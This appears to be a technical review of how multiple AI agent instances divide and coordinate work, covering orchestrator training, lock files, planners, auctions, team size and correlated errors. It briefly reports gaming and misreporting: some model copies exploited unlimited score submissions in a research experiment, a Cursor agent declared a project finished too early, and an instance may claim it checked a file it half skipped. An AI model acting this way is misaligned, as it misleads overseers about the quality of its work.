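K2.5 came ninth out of ten, despite its training as an orchestrator. It did comparatively well at diagnosing failures but badly on web tables, a task built from the WideSearch benchmark. Moonshot reports a score of 79.0 on WideSearch, but the setups differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The low score may be because K2.5 learned to manage copies of itself with its own tools and does worse with a mixed team under unfamiliar rules. It could also be because K2.5 is generally weaker at planning or combining results.

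The benchmark doesn't fully isolate skill at dividing work. On difficult math problems, GPT-5.4's teams scored 83.0, while the best pool model working alone scored 31.6. An orchestrator can put much of its own solution into the assignments, so the gap probably also reflects GPT-5.4's own mathematical ability. Gao and colleagues also had a language model grade each stage of the process. It consistently gave lower grades for combining the subagents' results than for dividing the problem or assigning the parts, so a good split may still end in a poor answer.

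K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, on average, but didn't get the largest speedup, which Gao and colleagues measured as the time the work would have taken in sequence divided by the time it actually took. Gemini 3 Flash got the largest speedup with a moderate number of parallel subagents, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as K2.5 with slightly fewer. A large group can save little time if its assignments are uneven. If ten subagents start together, and nine finish in one minute but the last takes ten, the group needs ten minutes for work that would have taken 19 in sequence.

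This measure has the same weakness as ThreadWeaver's bonus. If two subagents do the same one-minute job at the same time, they appear to halve the time because the baseline includes both jobs, even though one subagent alone would have finished just as soon. SwarmBench's savings therefore measure how well an orchestrator ran its chosen assignments in parallel, not whether they were worth running.

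### What developers have disclosed

Zhang divides an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to start a subagent, which agent to give a task, how the agents communicate, how to combine their results and when to stop. Zhang found no work in the survey that explicitly trains the decision to stop. A reward for the final result affects that decision only indirectly. If the last three subagents reported the same finding, for example, the orchestrator must determine whether a fourth would add anything. It has little incentive to stop if its reward doesn't account for the extra computing.

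Only eight of the 84 works attach rewards or credit to the orchestrator. Zhang selected the works by hand, so this count describes the collection and not the field.

In August 2025, Epoch AI forecast that training would replace handwritten coordination and said it wouldn't be surprised by major announcements within a year or two. It expected developers to use part of their growing computing budgets for trial and error among instances, partly to stop models from starting 50 agents for a simple task. It noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all advertised for specialists in multi-agent systems.

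Moonshot's announcement came five months later. According to Zhang, as of May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic described how agents run in parallel in their public material on the coding products Codex and Claude Code, but not whether they train those agents to coordinate. Anthropic, for example, described 16 instances of Claude building a compiler together. The companies may well train for coordination without saying so, and the forecast period runs until August 2027.

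Epoch AI also expected instances to share what they learn with one another and resolve conflicts in a shared workspace. In K2.5's training, subagents instead work in isolation and send their results to the orchestrator, and only the orchestrator learns from the outcome.

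## Assigned directions, task claims and auctions

A developer who rents access to a model usually can't train it to orchestrate, but can still change each instance's starting instructions and what it must do before taking on a task. Even a vague difference in these instructions can matter a good deal.

### Nine copies with different starting points

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open research problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The problem is a proxy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Each copy worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it could propose ideas, write code and train small models. The copies posted their findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code.

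The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of test cases right, and the strong model would get 80% if it learned from correct answers. A training method that brings the strong model to 75% recovers three-quarters of the gap:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{75-60}{80-60}=0.75.$$

In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

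Wen and colleagues ran one team of nine copies with distinct research directions and another without. The directions were deliberately vague. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives two examples: one copy's prompt recommended interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another's recommended reweighting the training data. The team with directions scored 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The team without directions improved more slowly and scored a little under 0.69, almost triple the human score.

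To see whether the copies were spreading out, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as data filtering, ensembles and self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions). At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use,

$$H=-\sum_j q_j\log_2 q_j,$$

where $q_j$ is the share of active copies working in family $j$. If all nine copies work in one family, the entropy is 0 bits. If each works in a different family, it is 3.17 bits. With six copies on self-training and the other three in a family each, it is 1.45. The copies without directions soon crowded into a few families, especially self-training, and their entropy collapsed. The directions prevented this.

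Entropy is only a rough guide to duplication, because two copies can run quite different experiments within one family. It also doesn't measure whether the less popular families were worth trying. The PGR here suggests that they were, but with one team in each condition, some of the difference between 0.97 and 0.69 could be luck. The directions also gave the copies research ideas, since a prompt that recommends interpretability tools suggests what to try as well as giving a copy a reason to differ from the others. Giving all nine copies the full list without assigning directions would separate these two effects.

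Both teams could submit answers for scoring an unlimited number of times. Some copies exploited this, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on math problems and 0.47 on coding, so it wasn't just tuned to the original data. But Anthropic saw no significant improvement when it tried one of the discovered methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

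The copies without assigned directions converged on similar methods despite sharing a forum. The forum may even have contributed to this, since a good score posted by one copy gives the others a reason to build on its method.

### Why more detailed instructions did worse

A copy assigned a direction such as reweighting the data can still change its plans. Wen and colleagues also tried a fixed workflow, in which each copy proposed ideas, wrote a plan and the code, ran a quick test, trained in full and analyzed the results. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, a copy following the workflow had to go on to full training anyway. Copies without a workflow first designed a small experiment to check the assumption, and trained in full only if it held.

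Assigning specific ideas also worked badly. Claude wrote a large pool of ideas in advance, but the pool leaned heavily towards self-training, so the assignments duplicated each other. Extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced this duplication but didn't eliminate it. Many of the ideas also sounded principled but didn't work, and committing to them in advance wasted compute that a copy would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results. An orchestrator that writes everyone's assignments could easily have the same problems, because it favors the same ideas as the instances it directs.

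Another option is an evolutionary search, which picks and modifies ideas according to their scores and can give extra weight to neglected directions. This keeps the ideas varied, but the search uses only the scores. If a training run fails because of one bad setting, the search may drop the whole direction, while a copy of the model that reads the training log can correct the setting and try again.

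These comparisons come from development runs that Wen and colleagues didn't repeat at full scale, but they fit the main result. A broad direction is enough to separate the copies, and each copy still decides what to do as its results come in.

### Claiming tasks with lock files

Giving each instance a starting direction divides the work once, but in a project with hundreds of small tasks, the instances have to divide it again whenever one of them finishes a task. Carlini used lock files for this in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. In early 2026, he had 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that can compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, at a cost of just under $20,000.

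Carlini's instances claimed tasks themselves, without an orchestrator. Before starting a task, an instance locked it by adding a small text file, named after the task, to a folder in the shared repository. Git, the software that manages the repository, rejects an upload from anyone whose copy is out of date. If two instances claimed the same task, the slower one had to download the latest version, found the other's file and chose another task. When an instance finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's and deleted its lock file, and a new session began.

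Carlini reports that instances usually took the "next most obvious" problem. Identical preferences do little harm under this system, because they only affect the order in which the instances take the tasks. In the two-bug game, the faster instance would claim the larger bug and the other would take the smaller one, which yields the full 1.6. Unlike the note that one of the libexpat agents left, Carlini's locks work even if the other instance hasn't checked for them, because the second upload fails.

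The locks worked well while the test suite contained many separate failures. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each instance tried to compile a different small program, such as SQLite or Redis. Then they got stuck on compiling the Linux kernel, which is a single huge task. Having 16 instances didn't help because every one hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

A lock on the whole task would only have left 15 instances idle, so Carlini changed the test to give the instances more bugs to choose from. He compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler that already handles the kernel, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. If it failed, the instance handed some of those files back to GCC and tried again, which narrowed the search. In the simplest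 case, with one bad file among 1,000, halving the list each time finds it in about ten builds.

Because each instance started from a different random set of files, each tended to find a different bug. If Claude's compiler mishandled 100 files and each of the 16 instances found one of them at random, they would find about 15 different files on average. The test program supplied the randomness, so the models' poor ability to randomize didn't matter. At the end, the instances still had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

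Carlini used the same trick for routine testing. Running every test took too long, so each instance ran a random 1% or 10% of them. An instance always got the same sample, which let it notice when its changes broke something. The samples differed between instances and together covered all the files.

The locks didn't stop two instances with different tasks from writing the same helper function. Carlini dealt with this by assigning one instance to find duplicate code and merge it.

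### Cursor's locks and planners

Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, had much less success with locks. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Wilson Lin, describes a system in which agents of equal status shared one coordination file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. It had to lock the file while making changes. Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it or changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents did as much work as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting.

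Carlini's instances each locked a single task, so a forgotten lock blocked only that task, whereas a forgotten lock on Cursor's shared file held up every instance. This probably explains much of the contrast between the two teams, though they also used different models and worked on different software.

Cursor then removed the lock. Agents could read the file at any time, and the system rejected a change only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still picked small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard parts of the project. A claim system can decide which agent gets a contested task, but it doesn't help when every agent avoids the task.

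Cursor therefore stopped letting worker agents choose their own tasks. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes several designs that Cursor tried instead. In one, a planner wrote a complete plan and an executor assigned the tasks, but each round had to wait for the slowest worker. Cursor then combined the planner and executor into one agent, but that agent had so many duties that it sometimes stopped launching workers, did the work itself or declared the project finished too early.

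In the design that Cursor kept, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes tasks but no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide it further. Each worker carries out one task on its own copy of the code, without contact with other workers, and then reports to the planner that assigned the task. The reports include problems and surprises, so the planner can revise its plan without waiting for all the workers to finish. In a week-long run that built a web browser, the system peaked at about 1,000 changes to the code per hour.

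Planners produced only a few tasks when the prompt asked for "many tasks", but they made much more ambitious plans when it asked for 20 to 100.

Lin found it better to allow some collisions. When Cursor required every change to be free of errors, a single typo could halt the system, as many agents tried to fix it at once and undid each other's work. Cursor got more done by tolerating a small, steady number of errors and fixing them before a release.

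Assigning tasks kept the workers from duplicating each other's work, but the planners began to duplicate each other's. Lin's later account, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, reports that two planners sometimes built the same component in different parts of the code because neither knew about the other. Cursor told planners to settle design questions themselves before delegating, and to ensure that no two branches of the project had to decide the same question. Planners also recorded decisions in shared documents, which the code had to reference. If two documents conflicted, another agent reconciled them.

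Cursor compared its old and new systems by having each write a version of the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. The table shows the runs that used the model Grok 4.5 in every role. Cursor stopped the old system's run in under two hours, while the new system's ran for four.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
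| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |

Three of the 54 packages were for SQL, the database query language, a clear sign of duplicated work. In another pair of runs, with Claude Fable 5 as the planner, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code for the database engine and the new one used 9,908. Cursor had changed many things at once, including the version-control software, the handling of merge conflicts and the review process, so these figures don't show how much the rules for planners contributed. Lin still considers duplication between planners the old system's biggest coordination failure.

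### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Mathematical proofs are easier to divide than software because each intermediate statement is precise and a computer can check its proof separately. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of instances of an internal Claude model wrote it in 11 days in the proof language Lean. The proof used 29,500 intermediate theorems and ran to 13 million lines.

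Several earlier attempts had failed because the instances made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated work, according to DAPLab (2026), a computer science lab at Columbia University. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform developed at Columbia that organizes a proof as a graph and links each statement to the smaller statements that together would prove it.

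Any instance could split a difficult statement into smaller ones, and the others could then query the graph for unproved statements that were ready to work on. If theorem T followed from lemmas A and B, one instance could prove A while another proved B. Neither had to edit the other's file, because Prove2Me stored each statement and its proof separately. Every statement also had a description in ordinary language, so an instance could check for an existing result before attempting a proof.

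The graph helped reduce duplication by showing which work remained, and the search function helped instances find work that others had finished under a different name. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who led the project, also set some priorities by occasionally telling the instances which major theorem to finish soon.

In November, Anthropic repeated the proof with a much larger team and simpler tools. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers, all running an early version of that model. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones) and told the lead to split up and assign the work. It told the helpers to expect assignments and to ask the lead if anything was unclear, and gave the team no other instructions on how to organize. The team finished in 28.7 hours.

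The instances used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. A database can prevent two instances from claiming the same task. A claim request enters an instance's name next to a task only if the space is still empty. If two requests arrive together, the database processes one first and the other fails, as a second lock file does in Git, but without a lock on the whole list. One reason Martin gives for choosing the database is that it handles simultaneous changes from 1,000 instances.

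The November team used a third as many output tokens as the September team, and its proof was a seventh as long. Less duplication may partly explain this, but the November team also had a newer model, a list of milestones and 47 lemmas that the September team had already proved. Anthropic didn't test the team without a lead or without the database, so it is hard to say which mattered more. A single lead can hardly supervise 999 helpers closely, so the claims in the database probably prevented much of the duplication.

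### Bidding for work

A list of claims gives each task to whichever instance claims it first, even if another could do it better. Auctions are meant to give it to the best candidate. Computer scientists have used them to divide work since at least 1980, when Reid Smith published the contract net protocol for networks of cooperating computers. A computer with a task to assign, called the manager, announces the task, its requirements and a deadline. Suitable computers reply with bids, and the manager awards the contract to the best bidder. The winner can split the task and announce the parts in the same way.

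A bid in this protocol can describe the bidder instead of stating a price. In Smith's example of a sensor network that tracks vehicles, a computer bids by listing its location and sensors, which is information the manager needs to assign the task well.

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, used prices, paid in virtual money. Their agents all run on the same model with fixed weights and differ only in their prompts. One part of an agent's prompt decides whether the agent is eligible to act in the current situation, and another tells it what to do. Each agent also has a bid and a balance. At every step, the eligible agent with the highest bid acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward from the task. If $W$ is an agent's balance, $b$ the winner's bid and $r$ the reward, then

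$$W_{\text{winner}}\leftarrow W_{\text{winner}}-b+r,\qquad W_{\text{previous}}\leftarrow W_{\text{previous}}+b.$$

Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 3 and a verifier bids 4, and they act in that order. A correct final answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 to the house, because nobody acted before it, and receives 3 from the executor, for a gain of 1. The executor also gains 1, and the verifier gains 6. If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses 4 and the other two still gain 1 each. Their income falls only later, when the verifier runs out of money and no other agent pays as much for the work they pass on.

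In Qi and colleagues' system, every agent pays rent between tasks, and the system removes agents with negative balances. To replace them, it writes variations on the prompts of rich agents and corrected versions of the prompts of failed ones. The first time a new agent is eligible, its bid is fixed slightly above the highest competing bid. This guarantees the agent at least one chance to act. If its bid is higher than its work is worth, it eventually goes bankrupt.

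These rules also work against duplicate agents. A close copy of a successful agent enters with a slightly higher bid and wins wherever both are eligible. The original then earns nothing there but still pays rent, so it survives only if it is useful in another situation. But the system doesn't divide simultaneous work, because only one agent acts at each step. It selects which agent does the next part of a job, which is closer to assigning roles on a production line than to spreading instances over hypotheses.

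Qi and colleagues tested the system on five kinds of task, using populations of 10 to 17 agents, according to John (2026) in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*. On a set of math problems, agents running Llama 3.1 8B (a small, older model) and limited to short outputs solved 15.9% at the start and, in the best run, 57.0% after training. The average over runs was 43.9%, below the 51.9% that the same model scored working alone without those limits.

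The auction's contribution is clearer in the financial research task, where each agent could use only one of four tools. The table shows accuracy after Qi and colleagues removed different parts of the system.

| System | Average run (%) | Best run (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single agent with all four tools | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Full system | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| No auction | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| No variations on successful agents | 33.5 | 60.0 |
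| No corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0 | 40.0 |

Removing the auction lowered the average by 4.5 points, which is less than one question on a 20-question test. Removing either way of improving the prompts lowered it far more. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from keeping good prompts and rewriting bad ones. The auction may help identify which prompts are good, but the evidence that bidding itself improves the division of labor is weak.

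### What bids reveal when the bidders are copies

The bids in *Economy of Minds* are fixed numbers, so they carry little information about the situation. John describes agents as judging how well suited they are to a task and bidding accordingly, but in the paper an agent judges only whether it is eligible. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model choose the bids, and found that the fixed rule worked better.

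Suppose instead that each instance bids its own estimate of how likely it is to succeed. Copies with the same context should make the same estimate, so the bids show how promising the task is but give no reason to prefer one instance over another. Breaking the tie at random still prevents duplication by giving the task to exactly one instance, but a lock file would do the same with less effort.

The bids would differ a little, but only because of noise from random sampling. If ten identical instances estimate their chance of success with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the highest bid will be about 15 points too high on average. The auction then picks the most overconfident instance, and anyone who plans around the winning bid will expect too much.

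Bids become useful when the instances' contexts differ. One instance may already have read the relevant code, or have access to a database the others can't open. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, tested this in a simulated market for answering questions about the news. It had eight search agents, two for each of four separate document collections, and a ninth agent that wrote the answer. All nine ran on the same small Gemini model. In each pair of search agents, one was prompted to search narrowly and the other broadly.

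In Gemp and colleagues' system, agents bought unfinished work from one another, much as in *Economy of Minds*, but learned how much to bid. Each agent had a small separate neural network that learned from past sales how much the work was worth to the agent and how far below that value it could bid. The researchers didn't have the language model name a price because models are poor judges of their own chances of success and their costs.

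In the last 100 rounds, the market answered 73.4% of questions correctly. A single agent running the same model scored 48.4% at about a third of the market's cost, and one running a larger Gemini model scored 78.8% at about ten times the market's cost. The market had an advantage over the small single agent because it had learned from earlier rounds. Its bids also relied on central ratings. Before each auction, another language model read the current state of the work and rated each agent's relevance from 0 to 10 for the bidding networks to use. An orchestrator could have assigned the work from the same information.

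Gemp and colleagues found that the market needs some overlap between agents to function. In a test on chains of translations, an agent with no competitor could win by bidding close to zero. The agent before it in the chain then received almost nothing, couldn't cover its costs and dropped out, and the failure spread back along the chain. With four competitors at each step and slight differences in their costs, every bidding method tested succeeded. A near-duplicate agent can therefore be useful as a rival bidder even if it never does the work.

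In a common type of auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. Two exact copies of a model bid the same amount, so the winner pays everything the work is worth to it and makes no profit. Gemp and colleagues point out that a business would have no reason to enter such a market. This matters if separate companies own the agents, but less if one developer runs all the instances, because the instances can't spend a profit and don't choose whether to take part.

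That developer may not need the payments either. Auctions use them to discourage bidders from misreporting how much they value a task, but instances working towards the same team score gain nothing by misleading the manager. Their bids can be short reports on their contexts, as in Smith's sensor network. When hundreds of instances have each read a lot, collecting these reports takes much less computing than having an orchestrator read all of it.

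Even accurate bids can produce a poor assignment if the manager awards tasks one at a time. Suppose two instances must each take one task, and they correctly report how many minutes they would need:

| | Fix the parser | Write the tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instance 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Instance 2 | 11 | 30 |

If the manager awards the parser first, instance 1 wins it and instance 2 has to write the tests, for a total of 40 minutes. If the manager collects bids on both tasks before awarding either, it can give the parser to instance 2 and the tests to instance 1, for a total of 23 minutes.

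## How many copies to run, and when overlap is worth paying for

Another instance is worth running if it adds more to the team score than it costs. Reducing duplication can raise or lower the best number of instances. Take the earlier example of four approaches, each worth 1, and suppose every instance costs 0.2. If the instances choose independently and each picks the same approach with probability 0.7, the fifth instance adds just over 0.20 on average and the sixth adds 0.18. The developer should therefore stop at five, for a net value of 1.23. If the instances choose all four approaches with equal probability, the best number rises to six and the net value to 2.09. If the developer assigns the approaches, the best number is four and the net value is 3.2.

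### A search for security flaws

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic gave 45 instances of Claude Mythos Preview the same prompt asking them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The instances shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate instance decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic pointed independent instances at set locations in the projects' core code.

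| | Coordinating team | Independent instances |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | 102,000 | 310,000 |

By these totals, the team was three times as efficient as the independent instances. But about half of the flaws it found were outside the core code, where the independent instances weren't looking. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to search anywhere. Testing the value of coordination would require running 45 instances with the same freedom but no forum.

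Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. That overstates the independent search's contribution, since the team had also found more than half of the 21 flaws it found. The independent search used 6.5 million tokens and added nine flaws to the team's total. The team kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, and at that rate it would have found about 64 more with the same number of tokens.

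The steady rate also suggests that the team was far from running out of flaws, which makes this an easy test of dividing labor. Anthropic doesn't report how many findings were rejected as duplicates, so it's unclear how much repeated work the forum prevented. The instances did build their own tools and specialize in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects such specialization to beat uncoordinated search in the future. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. A coordinating team running Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

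### One instance or several on the same budget

In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single instances with teams, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. The study covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Its preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), describes four kinds of team. In independent teams, instances worked separately and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. The other three kinds had an orchestrator, rounds of discussion among equals, or both. The table gives the preprint's average success rates for three of the five arrangements (the single instance and the four kinds of team).

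| Task | One instance (%) | Independent team (%) | Team with orchestrator (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Fixing software bugs | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one instance can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. Crafting an item requires looking up the recipe, moving the materials, and then crafting, in that order. The orchestrator still divided this work, sending one instance to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every instance could already see. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than a single instance.

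A single instance's success rate was the most reliable predictor of whether a team would help. Kim and colleagues find that more instances are unlikely to improve the result once that rate passes a threshold, which the preprint puts at about 45%. The threshold correctly predicted the effect of using a team in 94% of cases on the bug-fixing and command-line tasks, but the preprint's regression also includes data from those two tasks, which weakens this check. In one exception, a single instance succeeded on 63% of office tasks, but teams that discussed the work as equals reached 66%. Kim and colleagues present the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a setup, not as a universal principle.

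The rule is probably of little use for large projects. Trials in this study averaged 4,800 tokens, while the search for security flaws used about 600,000 per instance. The study's models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also more than a year old.

The study is less informative about duplication itself. Kim and colleagues define redundancy in one place as the average similarity of the instances' outputs and in another as the share of subtasks that more than one instance performed. Redundancy ranges from 0.41 in teams with an orchestrator to 0.50 in teams of equals. In their regression, redundancy helps slightly more in larger teams, which they attribute to error correction. But they assign each kind of team a single redundancy value for every task, so the regression can't separate the effect of repeated work from other differences between the kinds of team. The effect also disappears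 after a correction for testing many factors at once.

The token figures are also puzzling. The preprint reports that all the arrangements used the same number of reasoning tokens, but also that a single instance achieved about three times as many successes per token as a team with an orchestrator. Their overall success rates were nearly identical, at 46.6% and 46.3%. Both claims can be true only if the matched budget excludes some of the tokens that teams used, such as messages between instances. In that case the comparison is biased toward teams.

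### How large a team

Larger teams need more coordination. Kim and colleagues estimate that doubling a team's size roughly triples the number of turns it takes. They conclude that, on a fixed budget, each instance has too little left for its own reasoning once a team has more than three or four instances. Their test of teams with up to nine instances gave less clear-cut results. Teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven instances, while discussion teams running the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

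*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that on its app-building tasks, each agent uses the fewest tokens when the team has about eight agents. That isn't necessarily the best team size, because tokens per agent measures neither the quality of the app nor the total cost, which keeps rising as the team grows.

Results for coding teams conflict. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together do worse than one alone. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) tested teams of up to 16 workers and found that they beat single agents but cost substantially more. A team with better-allocated compute performed nearly as well as one made up entirely of strong models and cost 70% less. Where to use the expensive model may therefore matter as much as how many instances to run.

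*Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026) reports Anthropic's guidance that most developers don't need several agents, which typically use three to ten times as many tokens as one agent on an equivalent task. Some of the extra tokens are duplication, because each agent needs its own copy of the background material. The rest go to messages between agents and summaries of finished work.

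Subagents can also save tokens because their reading stays out of the main instance's context, as in Kimi's swarm. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) notes that accumulated reading in a long coding session slows the main instance's responses and raises the cost. By the same reasoning, a side task that needs little reading but a lot of background is better left to the main instance.

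### Choosing team size and rewards together

A larger team can also make rewards less effective. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, models a designer who chooses both the number of agents and their bonus. Each of $n$ identical agents chooses how much effort to make. The designer sees only a noisy measure of their total output, and pays each agent a fixed amount plus a bonus $b$ per unit of measured output. The noise has variance $G(n)\sigma^2$, where $G(n)$ grows faster than $n$.

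The agents dislike uncertain pay, so the designer has to compensate them for it. If a unit of output is worth $q$, $r$ measures how much the agents dislike risk and $c$ how costly effort is, the best bonus for a team of a given size is

$$b=\frac{q}{1+r\,c\,G(n)\,\sigma^2}.$$

More noise or a larger team lowers the best bonus, and the agents then work less. But the designer can also respond to noise by shrinking the team. When $G(n)=An^\gamma$ with $\gamma>1$, the best choices are

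$$n=\left(\frac{1}{(\gamma-1)\,A\,r\,c\,\sigma^2}\right)^{1/\gamma},\qquad b=q\,\frac{\gamma-1}{\gamma}.$$

When the designer also chooses the team size, the best bonus doesn't depend on the noise. With $q=1$, $A=1$, $\gamma=2$ and $rc\sigma^2=0.01$, the best team has ten agents, each with a bonus of 0.5. If the variance of the noise quadruples, the designer should halve the team to five and leave the bonus at 0.5. Keeping all ten would mean cutting the bonus to 0.2, and the designer's profit would be 20% lower than with five.

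Every agent's effort adds fully to the total, so duplication plays no part in this result. The team stays small only because a large one is hard to measure. The result also depends on agents caring about the risk to their own pay. Ray suggests that an agent might care if low payments could exhaust its budget and shut it down. This could apply to the agents that bid with virtual money, but not to an ordinary instance.

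A looser version of the idea does carry over to training. Each instance's contribution is harder to identify in a larger team with a shared score, so a developer struggling to adjust the reward might do better to train with fewer instances. Ray also considers paying a supervisor to reduce the noise, and finds that the best supervisors should oversee the best workers.

### Overlap as insurance

If a team's work has no overlap and one instance crashes, or claims a task and never finishes it, nobody else does its part. Korman and Rodeh consider the worst case in their search game, where players open boxes to find a treasure. If each box is assigned to only one searcher, an adversary who knows where the treasure is can stop that searcher before the search begins, and the team has no chance of finding it.

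The shared randomized plans they recommend guard against this. If a team adds extra searchers to a plan designed for $k$, it does at least as well as $k$ searchers would, no matter which ones fail, as long as the number that fail is no more than the number added.

For example, suppose a treasure is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, and three searchers can each open two. A fixed assignment can cover two boxes twice and the other two once. In the randomized plan, each searcher picks two boxes at random. In the last column, an adversary chooses who fails, knowing the plan and the treasure's location but not the random picks.

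| Plan | Nobody fails | One fails at random | The worst one fails |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed assignment | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| Randomized | 87.5% | 75% | 75% |

The fixed assignment is better on average, even when a searcher fails. Randomizing protects against the worst case, in which the searcher that fails is the one the search depended on. This could happen without an adversary if the hardest task is also the one most likely to crash an instance. With a fourth searcher, a fixed assignment could cover every box twice and succeed no matter which searcher failed.

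If a developer can detect failures, reassigning a failed instance's task to another instance is cheaper than planned overlap. Planned overlap is more useful when an instance fails without reporting it, for example by saying it checked a file when it skipped half of it.

The spare searchers also change what each one can earn, which may give them a reason to abandon the plan. Under the equal-share rule, if ten searchers have no reason to deviate from a plan, then with two spares no searcher can gain more than 20% by deviating. Under the exclusive rule, even one extra searcher can create a large incentive to deviate. Korman and Rodeh prove that this incentive stays small if the boxes have similar chances of holding the treasure. With ten searchers and two spares, the gain is at most 20% if the most likely box is no more than about 2.3 times as likely to hold the treasure as the least likely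 one.

### When copies make the same mistakes

Overlap can also catch mistakes, provided the instances don't all make the same ones. If three instances each answer a question wrongly 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 10.4% of the time. Now suppose that with probability $\rho$ all three give the same answer, right or wrong, and otherwise they answer independently. If each is wrong with probability $e$, the vote is wrong with probability

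$$\rho\,e+(1-\rho)(3e^2-2e^3).$$

Here $\rho$ is also the correlation between any two instances' errors. At a correlation of 0.5, the vote is wrong 15.2% of the time, and at 0.9 it is wrong 19% of the time. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* found correlations close to 1 for one model's repeated judgments. At that level, a vote of three instances costs three times as much as a single judgment and is hardly more accurate.

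Discussion among copies doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. Anthropic had groups of four copies choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they shared favored the worse option, while facts each known to only one copy favored the better one. After discussion, a majority chose the better option in about 85% of groups running Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% of groups running the other models. Four voters tossing coins would produce that majority 31% of the time, and a single instance given all the facts was right almost every time. The copies agreed mostly because they had evidence in common, so counting their votes counted the same evidence several times.

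In Kim and colleagues' preprint, teams whose members or orchestrator checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single instance. The reduction was largest, at 31.4%, in financial analysis, where the answers are numbers that are easy to compare. Independent teams made 4.6% more errors than a single instance. But teams with an orchestrator completed about as many tasks overall as a single instance, so they apparently lost the gains from checking elsewhere.

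The preprint also reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in each run's record. But the share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single instance.

There is limited evidence that mixing different models to make their errors less alike improves results. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Mixed teams that discussed the work as equals scored 2 percentage points higher than teams of identical models, largely because of their stronger members. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower than teams made up only of the strong model.

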